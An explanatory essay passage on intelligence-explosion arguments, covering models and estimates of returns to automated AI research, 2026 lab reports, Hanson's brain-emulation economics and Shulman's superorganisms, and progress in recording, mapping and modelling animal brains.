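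In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the argument's assumption about growth. He holds that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, that a process with many parts is eventually limited by the slowest, and that physical limits eventually slow any growth. People who predict a long acceleration therefore need strong evidence, and he finds that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides it.

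Evidence from other industries supports him on the first point. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' finding that research effort has risen while research productivity has fallen across many industries, products and firms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply this pattern to Good's argument. Steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research, so better technology does not speed up its own improvement without some other feedback.

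AI could offset the rising difficulty of research by doing the research itself. A semiconductor firm that needs more researchers has to find and pay more people, whereas an AI company can run more copies of its best model. *From Grind to Grasp* makes the general point that progress can accelerate even if each improvement takes more work than the last, so long as the amount of work people and machines can do grows faster than the amount required. Thorstad's observation that ideas get harder to find is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion. Judging whether one will happen requires comparing how fast the research gets harder with how fast the workforce grows.

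### A model of the loop

Eth and Davidson make this comparison for a future in which AI can do every part of AI research. They hold the number of chips fixed and ask whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion.

The argument starts with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1.1, and the infinite series of doublings finishes within 8 months. Research gets harder in both cases. The explosion happens when the number of papers required less than doubles each time, because the number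 of researchers exactly doubles.

One number, r, captures the difference. It is the number of times software doubles when the cumulative amount of research doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. There are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, which halves the time, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. When r is above 1 progress speeds up, when it is below 1 progress slows down, and when it is exactly 1 the doublings keep a steady pace.

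If r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes about 8.5 and the third takes 6. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take a little under 40 months, and any number of doublings would fit within about 41. As with Solomonoff's equations, a prediction of infinite progress in a finite time means that the model has to break down at some point, and Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress eventually.

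With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last. Starting from 12 months again, five doublings take nearly ten years. But the starting pace matters as much as r does. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software already doubles in efficiency about every six months, and they suggest that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, software would improve 32-fold in about ten months even with r = 0.7, before progress slowed further. An r below 1 would therefore rule out an explosion in this model, but software could still improve enough within a year to be very disruptive.

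The fast start depends on running many copies of an AI system at once. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so the chips that trained a leading model in 2025 could then run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies, and Eth and Davidson expected this number to reach many millions within a few years. They also caution that the first systems to match human researchers might need thousands of seconds of computing to do what an expert does in one second of thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, at least until the software became more efficient.

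### Estimates of r

Most available estimates come from the research institute Epoch AI, which compared how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. The table gives its central estimate for five kinds of software. The other columns show the results of the formula above, assuming that AI does all the research and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Software | Estimate of r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time within which all doublings fit |
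|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 | no limit; progress slows |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 1.1 | 0.94 | about 16 years |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 | about 5.6 years |
| Reinforcement learning, use of training data | 1.6 | 0.77 | about 4.4 years |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 0.61 | about 2.6 years |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision, and they report a preliminary analysis by Epoch in which r for language models is at least as high. They conclude that r is probably above 1. The evidence is weak, because Epoch's 5th-to-95th percentile range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both a fizzle and a rapid explosion. The vision figure also measures how efficiently people can train a system, while the toy model is about how efficiently they can run one. But counting only efficiency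 gains leaves out new abilities, which have probably mattered more, so the true figure could be higher.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adds that few fields of software have detailed records over time, and that the simple model can overstate the case when progress in one kind of software depends on progress elsewhere. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reviewed similar estimates in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), and they don't think past data will settle the question. One reason is that as the number of researchers grew, they also had far more computing power each year. If some of the progress came from using that computing power, an estimate that credits all of it to the researchers is too high for a world in which the number of chips is fixed.

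### Experiments and chips

AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. Eth and Davidson discuss two ways this could slow the loop in which AI improves AI. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation can take months. They reply that better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for experiments and training runs, so both could get faster as the software improves.

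This works only if choosing experiments well can reduce the number that have to be run. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power, using data on how AI companies responded when the relative prices of the two changed. The results were inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues show how one part that AI cannot improve can limit overall progress. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing to zero, the total would fall by only half. Progress would be rapid at first, then very slow until AI learned to improve the other process too. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that runs at 50 per cent of the chip's maximum speed, for example, can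 never get more than twice as fast.

Such uneven progress seems likely. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare research to picking fruit, some of which hangs too high for AI agents. Agents can improve the way people prompt a finished model, because each attempt takes little computing and they can see at once whether it worked. The main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is harder for them to improve, because it takes a lot of computing to test whether a change that helps a small model will also help a very large one.

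A more serious difficulty is Hans Gundlach and colleagues' finding that algorithms have improved much more for large training runs than for small ones. In the most extreme case, an improvement does nothing until somebody has enough chips to use it, so an explosion in software would stall until factories produced more. However, another possible explanation is that companies expected to have more chips every year, so their researchers had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers or their AI systems might look for and find different methods.

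### What the laboratories reported in 2026

By 2026 AI had begun to do some of the work of developing AI, so researchers no longer had to rely entirely on analogies with other industries. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this is speeding up its work. It describes a system that could design and develop its own successor without help, but says "We are not there yet" and that such a system is not inevitable.

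Most of the more specific figures come from the companies themselves. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that each of its engineers added about eight times as much code to its systems per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company also compared Claude with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Models released in 2025 did better half of the time, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did better 64 per cent of the time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

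These numbers show that the companies use AI heavily and find it valuable. But the numbers are poor measures of progress, because writing eight times as much code does not mean making eight times as many discoveries, and the companies have an interest in reporting impressive figures. Results on tests of research skill are mixed. Models generally do better at optimisation tasks than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

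*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this growing participation from the loop that Good had in mind. Such a loop could include people, AI agents and automated tests, and no single program would have to rewrite its own code. But the improvements in one cycle must increase the capacity to make further improvements, and more AI involvement alone does not show that they do.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

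Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure this. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training chips. Their calculation traces one pass through the feedback loop.

Algorithms have improved about threefold a year, and the amount of research has grown at about the same rate. The return to research, which is Eth and Davidson's r, is therefore 1, exactly on the borderline. Ability is then measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those points must make research roughly twice as productive, so each point must raise productivity by about 15 per cent.

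To find the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of this period, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would then make research only about 1.5 times as productive, so the loop would not sustain itself.

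The fourfold figure is very likely too high, because engineers are judging their own work and their labour is only part of what research requires. In a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Even a doubling of productivity over 16 points is a gain of less than 5 per cent per point.

Other errors could reverse the result. The 9 per cent is an average, and the authors think the return has been rising. If nearly all of a fourfold gain had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, the return over those 8 points would be about 19 per cent, well above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate the authors cite is that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold, which would make the return to research about 2.1 and lower the threshold to between 7 and 8 per cent, below the 9 per cent average. But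 research effort may have grown much faster than threefold since companies began using so much AI for coding, which would raise the threshold again.

So the calculation does not show that the loop is safely below the point of acceleration. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose". They consider data, computing power and the limits of AI's research skills as possible reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

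The result also does not refute Eth and Davidson's argument. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop while people still do much of the research. Eth and Davidson considered what would happen once AI does all of it, when doubling software efficiency would by itself double the research workforce. The loop could be too weak in 2026 but strong enough after full automation, if r is above 1 and chips do not limit it.

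Even a self-sustaining loop might produce a narrower result than Good imagined. Chalmers anticipated this in 2010 by distinguishing a self-amplifying ability, such as programming, from the abilities people care about, such as doing science or making peace. An explosion in programming would lead to an explosion in the others only if they are linked. Cunningham and colleagues consider it more likely that acceleration in the near term will be narrow, covering tasks whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as those in software and mathematics. It might spread later, for example if the narrow systems discovered a way to learn new tasks from very few examples.

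Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to a singularity was a lack of will. People or machines might not want to create more intelligent systems, or somebody might stop them. There are early signs of such resistance, although it is aimed at data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations would also slow the self-improvement loop if progress in algorithms still depends on more chips.

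## The case for brain emulation as the driver

An intelligence explosion needs machines that keep getting cleverer. Hanson has argued since the 1990s that machines no cleverer than people could change the world just as drastically if factories can make them in large numbers. He expected those machines to be emulations, because he thought people would probably learn to copy a brain before learning to design a mind.

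### Copying without understanding

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compares emulation to porting a program, which means moving it to a different kind of computer, and compares building AI from scratch to writing a new program. Someone porting an old accounting program has to understand its programming language but doesn't need to know any accounting, while someone writing a new accounting program does.

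For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of its small units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Researchers would need a model of how each kind of unit changes when signals reach it, and a scan of one brain that records the state and connections of every unit. If both are good enough, the running model will respond to the world much as the original did, even if nobody can explain why. Hanson thinks good enough models of the units must exist, though they may be hard to find. Physics and biochemistry act locally, so each unit reacts only to what reaches it. A living brain also keeps working through constant small disturbances, so a copy should tolerate small errors.

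In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) draw the same distinction between knowing how a piece of the brain responds to signals and knowing why it is organised that way. An emulation needs only the first kind of knowledge, but they add that the second may help researchers record only what matters. This concession is significant because Kurzweil came to doubt that anyone could tell the important details from the noise without a working model of human intelligence.

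Nearly all of the benefit of developing brain emulation comes at the end. Hanson expects that a copy with a small but important fault, such as in how hormones regulate its emotions, would go mad and be useless as a worker. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes emulation as stealing a technology instead of designing it. If an advanced civilisation had locked its machines in a nearby building, people might spend years improving their lock-picking tools without getting any of the machines, then suddenly have them all.

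### Why Hanson expected AI from scratch to be slow

Hanson's belief that AI would progress slowly began as an impression from nine years in the field, and he admitted that many AI researchers disagreed. Because the brain is one of the most complex systems known, he thought computers might match its power long before programmers could write equally intelligent software. If so, copying brains would for a time be the only way to use the hardware fully.

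From 2012 he looked for better evidence. He asked people he met who had worked in AI for at least twenty years what share of the distance to human ability their own subfield had covered in that time. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book, he reported that they typically said 5 to 10 per cent, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate per twenty years, the whole distance would take two hundred to four hundred years.

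AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers Hanson had collected by 2017. The last column below extrapolates some of them, assuming a constant pace.

| Subfield | Researcher and year | Share covered in 20 years | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 |
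| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | past human level 20 years earlier | none |

These are the opinions of about fifteen people. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that they conflicted with other surveys, in which experts expected human-level AI within thirty or forty years. She suggested that Hanson might by chance have asked researchers who worked in slow subfields or were hard to impress.

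A larger survey in 2016 asked machine learning researchers a similar question. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates both sets of answers from 2020 to estimate the wait for human-level AI. The answers from Hanson's respondents imply a median wait of 372 years, and the 107 usable answers from 2016 imply 36. Hanson objected that many people in the 2016 survey had not been in their field for twenty years. Only eight had, and their answers imply a wait of 142 years, compared with 24 for people with less than ten years' experience.

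Veterans may have a longer view, but if progress is accelerating, their answers will be too pessimistic, because they average recent years with slow early ones. Suppose a field covers 5 per cent of the distance in fifteen years and another 15 per cent in the next five. Someone who worked through all twenty years reports 20 per cent, which implies 80 more years. Someone who worked only the last five saw the field cover almost 16 per cent of the distance that remained when they arrived, which implies about 27 more. In the 2016 survey, 67 per cent said that progress in their area was accelerating. Even in Hanson's own list, four of the nine people whose answers on this were recorded saw acceleration, and only two saw a slowdown.

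The method also assumes that subfields advance separately. If one general technique improves translation, question answering and programming together, as large language models did, the past pace of each subfield is a poor guide to its future pace.

### One lawyer, many copies

Hanson's economic argument starts with one emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about having copies of herself. Suppose, for illustration, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and running an emulation costs $20,000. A lender offers to pay for the hardware for a second copy. The copy would start with no possessions, but she could repay the loan from her wages and still have plenty left, so the original agrees.

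The same offer remains attractive for the third copy and the thousandth. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so the wage falls until it reaches the lowest pay that any capable emulation will accept, which cannot stay below the cost of the hardware and energy needed to run her. Even if most emulations found this prospect horrible and refused to make copies, one willing lawyer with access to loans could supply the whole market. There would be more contract lawyers than before, but many of the previous ones would be out of work, and much of the profession might consist of copies of one woman.

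In professions where no emulation has experience, lenders could pay to train one and recover the cost by copying it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines training one emulation for a job and making a million copies. As with software, the first copy would be expensive and the rest cheap. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson guesses that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

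He expected emulations to meet some resistance in the labour market at first. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. People learn most jobs from their co-workers, and an emulation gains little from thinking much faster than its co-workers while they are still human. A thousand copies of one person may also be short of new ideas. These obstacles shrink as emulations come to work mostly with one another.

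Competition would also change the typical worker. Lenders would look for people who are capable, flexible and willing to work hard for little pay, so these people would have the most copies. Hanson expects this selection to favour emulations who see the end of a short-lived copy much as someone sees an evening they were too drunk to remember. Few emulations would have children, since copying a trained adult is much cheaper than raising a child. He thinks copies of a few dozen people might soon fill almost every kind of job.

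### Growth when factories make workers

Cheap lawyers would not by themselves make a Singularity. Hanson's larger claim is about what happens when investors can buy labour in the way they now buy machines. In 1994 he used a standard economic model in which output is a product of powers of labour and capital, and in 2008 he noted that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Together these suggest roughly

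output = capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3).

If machines and buildings double while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 26 per cent, because there are too few people to use the new equipment. Doubling output through capital alone would take eight times as much of it. If labour and capital both double, output doubles too. At present investors can buy more machines, but new workers have to be raised and educated. With emulations, buying computers also adds workers, so the economy can double as fast as it can double its stock of computers, machines and buildings.

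Hanson thinks that being able to make workers on demand could by itself double or quadruple growth rates. The price of computing also falls much faster than the economy grows. If it kept halving every sixteen months, the recent rate Kurzweil gives, a constant budget would buy twice as many workers after each halving. Faster growth would also fund more computer research, which would make later workers even cheaper.

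Machines have been taking over human tasks for centuries without causing such an explosion. To explain this, Hanson pictures the tasks in an economy as a landscape and the ability of machines as a rising sea. When machines take over a task, the people who used to do it earn less, as saddle makers did when cars arrived. But the remaining human tasks become more valuable, which is how mass production raised the pay of car designers. So far the gains have mostly outweighed the losses. An emulation, however, is about as good as a person at nearly everything, relative to its cost. In Hanson's landscape, this makes most of the remaining land a flat plateau, and a small further fall in the price of hardware floods all of it at once.

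In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson estimates the speed of growth with a simpler calculation. A typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. If factories could make everything that factories need, including the workers, the economy could double every few months. This estimate is probably too fast, because the value of a factory's output includes parts and materials from other mines and factories, which would also have to double. But the calculation does show that the human population now limits growth, because it takes decades to double.

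As Hanson says in the IEEE Spectrum article, none of this requires a machine to be more intelligent than a human. Growth comes from the number of workers and, later, from their speed. He calculated in 1994 that an emulation in a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could move and think some 260 times as fast as a person, since a smaller body can complete its movements in proportionally less time. Billions of these workers could live in one high-rise building. Such growth without greater-than-human intelligence would be a Singularity in the loose sense but not in Chalmers's core sense.

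Whether brain emulation would make people richer depends on who counts as a person. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), complains that Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* tacitly assumes that emulations are just as human as we are. He argues that if Hanson were really agnostic about this, about half the book would be about biological humans, but only about 2 per cent is. This criticism doesn't affect the growth forecast, because employers need an emulation's work whether or not it has an inner life, but it does affect the conclusion about living standards. If emulations are people, income per person falls to the price of a little hardware and electricity. If they aren't, the population consists of biological humans, who can no longer live on their wages but whose land and shares grow in value about as fast as the economy. People who own neither would depend on taxes or charity.

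### Foraging, farming and industry

Hanson divides economic history into eras, each with a fairly steady doubling time. He argues that farming and industry would have seemed absurd before they began, just as an economy that doubles every few weeks or months seems absurd to people used to growth of a few per cent a year.

| Era | Doubling time | Doublings in the era | Speed-up over the era before |
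|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | 9 | |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 | 60-fold |

The foraging figure is based on population, which grew from about 10,000 early humans to about 4 million over 2 million years. That 400-fold increase is slightly under nine doublings. For the later eras, Hanson uses estimates of world output by the economic historians Bradford DeLong and Angus Maddison. Maddison's figures show that growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, which gives little support to Kurzweil's idea that everything is constantly accelerating. In Hanson's version, growth stays at one rate for a very long time and then changes abruptly.

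If the next change resembles these, the economy's doubling time will shrink by a factor of between 60 and 250, from today's fifteen years to between three months and about three weeks. The article prints "a week to a month", which doesn't follow from its own figures. Hanson calculates that if the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the pace of growth at the time, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign. Within another two years it might have grown a millionfold.

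Three eras contain only two changes of speed, which could fit many patterns. Hanson treats 60 and 250 as a range, but they could also be a trend, since the speed-up fell from nearly 280 (250,000 ÷ 900) to 60. If it fell by the same proportion again, the next would be about 13-fold, and the economy would double roughly every fourteen months. That would still be extraordinary, but it is about twenty times slower than Hanson's fastest figure, and the same data support it equally well.

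Dates are even less certain. Hanson wrote in 2008 that the next change already seemed overdue, because the earlier eras had lasted nine and seven doublings. He also speculated that the growth of animal brains formed an earlier era of sixteen doublings, and on that basis expected the change by about 2075, although six more doublings at fifteen years each would last until nearly 2100. In 1998, using a different growth model, he had read historical trends as pointing to a change in roughly a century and a half, according to an abstract in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*.

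The old figures are also doubtful. A reader of Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, pointed to the economic historian Gregory Clark's harsh criticism of Maddison's numbers for the years before 1820. Hanson himself objected there that the printed opening of his article, in which he "expects" another great discontinuity, was too bold. His last draft had said only that one "may" come.

The Industrial Revolution is the best documented of these changes, and it is enough on its own to show that growth rates can jump. But the historical pattern doesn't show what will cause the next jump, so for that Hanson relies on the argument about labour. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each make up a small part of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one of them would do little for total output, and only the shortage of human time is large enough to matter.

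### Copies with a common purpose

Hanson's emulations are ordinary people with ordinary self-interest, apart from their numbers. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would soon favour superorganisms instead, meaning groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

The advantage comes from being able to delete copies freely. Human performance varies a great deal over a day, and people need sleep. An employer could save an emulated programmer's state at nine in the morning, when she is rested and alert. For each short task, the employer would start a fresh copy from that state, let her work for less than an hour, then delete her and run another fresh copy on the same computer. The firm would always have a rested programmer. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold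 for any task that a copy can finish quickly. A self-interested copy would try to escape deletion, but a member of a superorganism would accept it.

Larger gains might come from experiments. A superorganism could teach the same subject to thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best pupil as the template for the next generation and delete the others. It could also try changes to the emulation software that mimic drugs, surgery or genetic differences. Most would damage the mind, but a few might improve it. An economy of ordinary minds could therefore begin to produce better ones without a theory of intelligence.

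Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would make them suitable. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country. Even someone who cares only about her own future copies has a reason to encourage solidarity among them. If she will become both B and C, and cares equally about each, she would like B and C to care equally about each other.

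If wages are at subsistence, a group with even a modest advantage can outbid everyone else for computers. A country could ban such groups, but Shulman expects rivalry between countries to undermine the ban, because a country that allowed them might soon outgrow the others. He also imagines a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attackers. Self-interested attackers would each face a nine in ten chance of death, but a superorganism could see the losses as routine and quickly restore its numbers, using the spoils of war to build new hardware.

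In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that Shulman overrates shared values. Evolution and business both produce strong loyalty within small units, such as a body or a team, but much less within a species or a nation. Keeping values the same across a large system takes a lot of resources, and agents who agree perfectly about goals can still coordinate poorly. He argues that property, contracts and trade already achieve most of what Shulman wants. Before being copied, an emulation could even agree that the copy's life will end when the copy can no longer pay for its computer.

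Hanson also points out that constantly returning to one saved copy sacrifices learning. If a thousand copies each adapt to a different job, it may be impossible to merge what they have learned into one mind. A single version fairly good at all the jobs will lose to specialists at each of them. This is a strong objection for work that depends on experience, but it hardly applies to Shulman's case of the short task, where the copy has nothing to learn. Hanson grants that workers who are all copies of one highly trained emulation would find it easier to agree on values, but he sees no reason for that agreement to spread much further.

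### Whether emulations would soon build AI

Even if emulations came first, they might not stay in charge for long. Emulated researchers would be numerous and fast, and AI would be an obvious thing for them to work on. If human researchers needed another century to build AI from scratch, the same number of emulated researchers running a hundred times as fast would have a century of working time in one calendar year.

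Hanson accepted in 1994 that the era of uploads would end when human-level AI became cheap enough to compete, or when people understood the brain well enough to redesign it substantially. But he argued that the era might still seem very long to those living in it. Uploads running at a hundred times human speed would experience five centuries in five calendar years. That is a good reason to study the era, but it doesn't show that AI would arrive late in calendar time.

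A better reply starts from Hanson's observation that computers would seem slow to fast minds. Three months of training a large AI model would feel like twenty-five years to a researcher running at a hundred times human speed. Speed would therefore help much more with theory than with experiments, and modern AI depends heavily on experiments. More researchers could run more experiments, but only by using computers that could otherwise run profitable emulated workers. AI might still follow within a few years, but in an economy that doubled every month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in the first year, and emulation would have caused that growth.

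### The slow-AI premise after 2020

Progress in AI since 2020 is a more serious problem for Hanson, because his argument depends on emulation arriving before human-level AI. He addressed this in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. He put the median date for human-level AI at about 2150, was "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on that. He guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first.

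In 1983, impressive demonstrations convinced him that AI was close to human ability, and he left his physics studies for Silicon Valley to work on it. By his account, similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and people misjudge the remaining distance each time because they can't see the complexity of their own minds through introspection. He preferred to judge progress by earnings. Human labour still earned vastly more than AI did, and AI's share had been growing very slowly.

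By 2026 that measure was no longer "rising very slowly". 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reviews the evidence that changed many experts' minds within months. A post of the same title about the episode reports that AI models could complete software engineering tasks that take a professional a full day, and that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400 per cent. That rate cannot last, because at that pace revenue would equal the whole world's output in 2028. AI still earns only a tiny part of what people earn, and 80,000 Hours also explains why long timelines remain possible.

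Some of the survey's answers have aged better than others. Cardie's answer implied that natural language processing would reach human ability in about 2093, and Kautz's answer on language implied nearly 2200. Both dates are hard to believe now that language models hold conversations and write working programs. Dollar's pessimism about robotic grasping may hold up better, and this matters for Hanson's growth argument because factories that build factories need manual dexterity as well as intelligence.

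Hanson still speaks about brain emulation, and gave a talk on his book, listed as *The Age of EM* (2026), at a Foresight Institute meeting in Puerto Rico. Judging by the titles in his blog's *Archive*, he wrote mostly about morality and cultural change in September 2026, with one post on AI, "Don't Other AIs", on the 25th. In Overcoming Bias' *AI is Acceleration*, which appeared by February 2026, he writes that recent events have taught us little new about the social effects of AI. That claim is about what AI will do once it arrives, so he could be right about it and still be wrong about the date.

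In the same essay, Hanson applies his old argument about wages to "AIs (and ems)". People can increase the number of either very quickly, so once AI can replace nearly all human labour, human wages should fall to what it costs to keep an AI running. He advises people to insure against losing their jobs. The contract lawyer of 1994 could be a language model, provided that it can do the whole job and costs little to copy. Hanson's economic argument therefore requires human-level machines, but not necessarily brain emulations. If AI reaches that level first, it could start the growth that he predicted for emulations, though he thinks a world of emulations would preserve much more of what most people value about being human.

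## What emulating a brain takes, and how far it has got

Hanson's argument assumes that good models of brain cells, combined with one sufficiently detailed scan, would produce a working copy of a brain. Researchers are testing parts of this assumption on small animals. They record an animal's neurons, map the wiring, and build a running model from the results. To get both kinds of data from the same animal, they have to record first, because mapping destroys the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

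### Recording a living brain

Most neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and an ideal recording would catch every spike from every neuron. Electrodes can time single spikes to the millisecond, but they typically reach only hundreds to a few thousand cells and damage the tissue they pass through. In calcium imaging, researchers genetically engineer an animal so that its neurons glow when active, then film them through a microscope. This method can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but it usually takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second and misses individual spikes in many kinds of neuron.

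Voltage imaging, a newer method, uses proteins that respond to the electrical signal itself. One team used it to follow 25,000 to 33,000 neurons, at most a third of the brain, in a single larval zebrafish at more than 200 pictures a second. Scanners outside the skull can cover the whole human brain but can't distinguish single neurons.

According to *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the 2025 report's project lead, researchers in the 1980s could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 data points a second. They can now sample a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million data points a second. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion data points a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human, which are 700 and 860,000 times what today's best recordings capture. Schons expects complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain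 infeasible in the near term, because many neurons lie too deep to see with a microscope and electrodes do too much damage.

Modellers use recordings of brain activity to set a model's parameters and check its predictions. Recordings alone often can't determine the parameters, because different values can produce the same activity. Researchers can narrow the possibilities with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. They switch a neuron on or off and record what changes elsewhere, which distinguishes activity the neuron causes from activity that only coincides with its own.

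### Mapping the wiring

Technicians cut slices tens of nanometres thick from a preserved brain. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.) They image each slice with an electron microscope, in pixels about 10 nanometres wide, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across.

The software that traces neurons through these images sometimes splits one neuron into pieces, which loses some of the cell's connections, or merges two neurons into a cell that never existed. People have to find and correct these errors. Schons reports that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches. A mouse has about 70 million neurons. At 40 hours each, correcting them all would take 2.8 billion hours, or 1.4 million years of full-time work for one person.

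Three recent tools could reduce this labour. PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, has learned what real neurons look like and rejects implausible joins. Schons credits it with cutting human proofreading about 80-fold, but proofreading a mouse brain would still take some 17,500 years of work. In expansion microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in a polymer that swells, which enlarges the tissue enough for an ordinary light microscope to show the synapses. The research organisation E11 Bio adds protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own combination of colours, so software can match pieces of the same cell.

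Expansion microscopy can also show which chemicals a synapse uses and which receptors receive them, because technicians can stain the expanded tissue for these molecules. The molecules affect how strongly one neuron acts on another, but electron microscope images are grey and give little information about them.

### Making a model that runs

In a running model, each neuron is an equation. A common simple choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage V follows

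τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + input.

V₀ is the resting voltage, and τ (tau) sets how fast the cell returns to it. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a signal to the cells it connects to, and V resets. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments and calculate how charged particles flow through channels in its membrane. Even a fairly simple neuron model has 100 to 10,000 adjustable numbers, and the most detailed have millions.

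The model also needs a body, real or simulated, because a brain's output changes what it senses next. For example, a fish that turns left sees a different scene. Researchers can then compare the model's neural activity and behaviour with the animal's.

### How much detail to copy

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap listed eleven possible levels of brain modeling, adapted from a scheme by John Fiala. Each level after the first adds detail to the one before.

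| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing, without neurons |
| 2 | Connections between brain regions |
| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity |
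| 8–9 | States of protein complexes, and their positions in the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

At the coarsest levels, modellers need to know what brain regions compute, and nobody understands that well. At the finer levels, they can rely on familiar physics but need enormous amounts of data and computing. In an informal poll at the workshop that led to the roadmap, the consensus was that emulation would require a model between levels 4 and 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might do, and two thought levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first.

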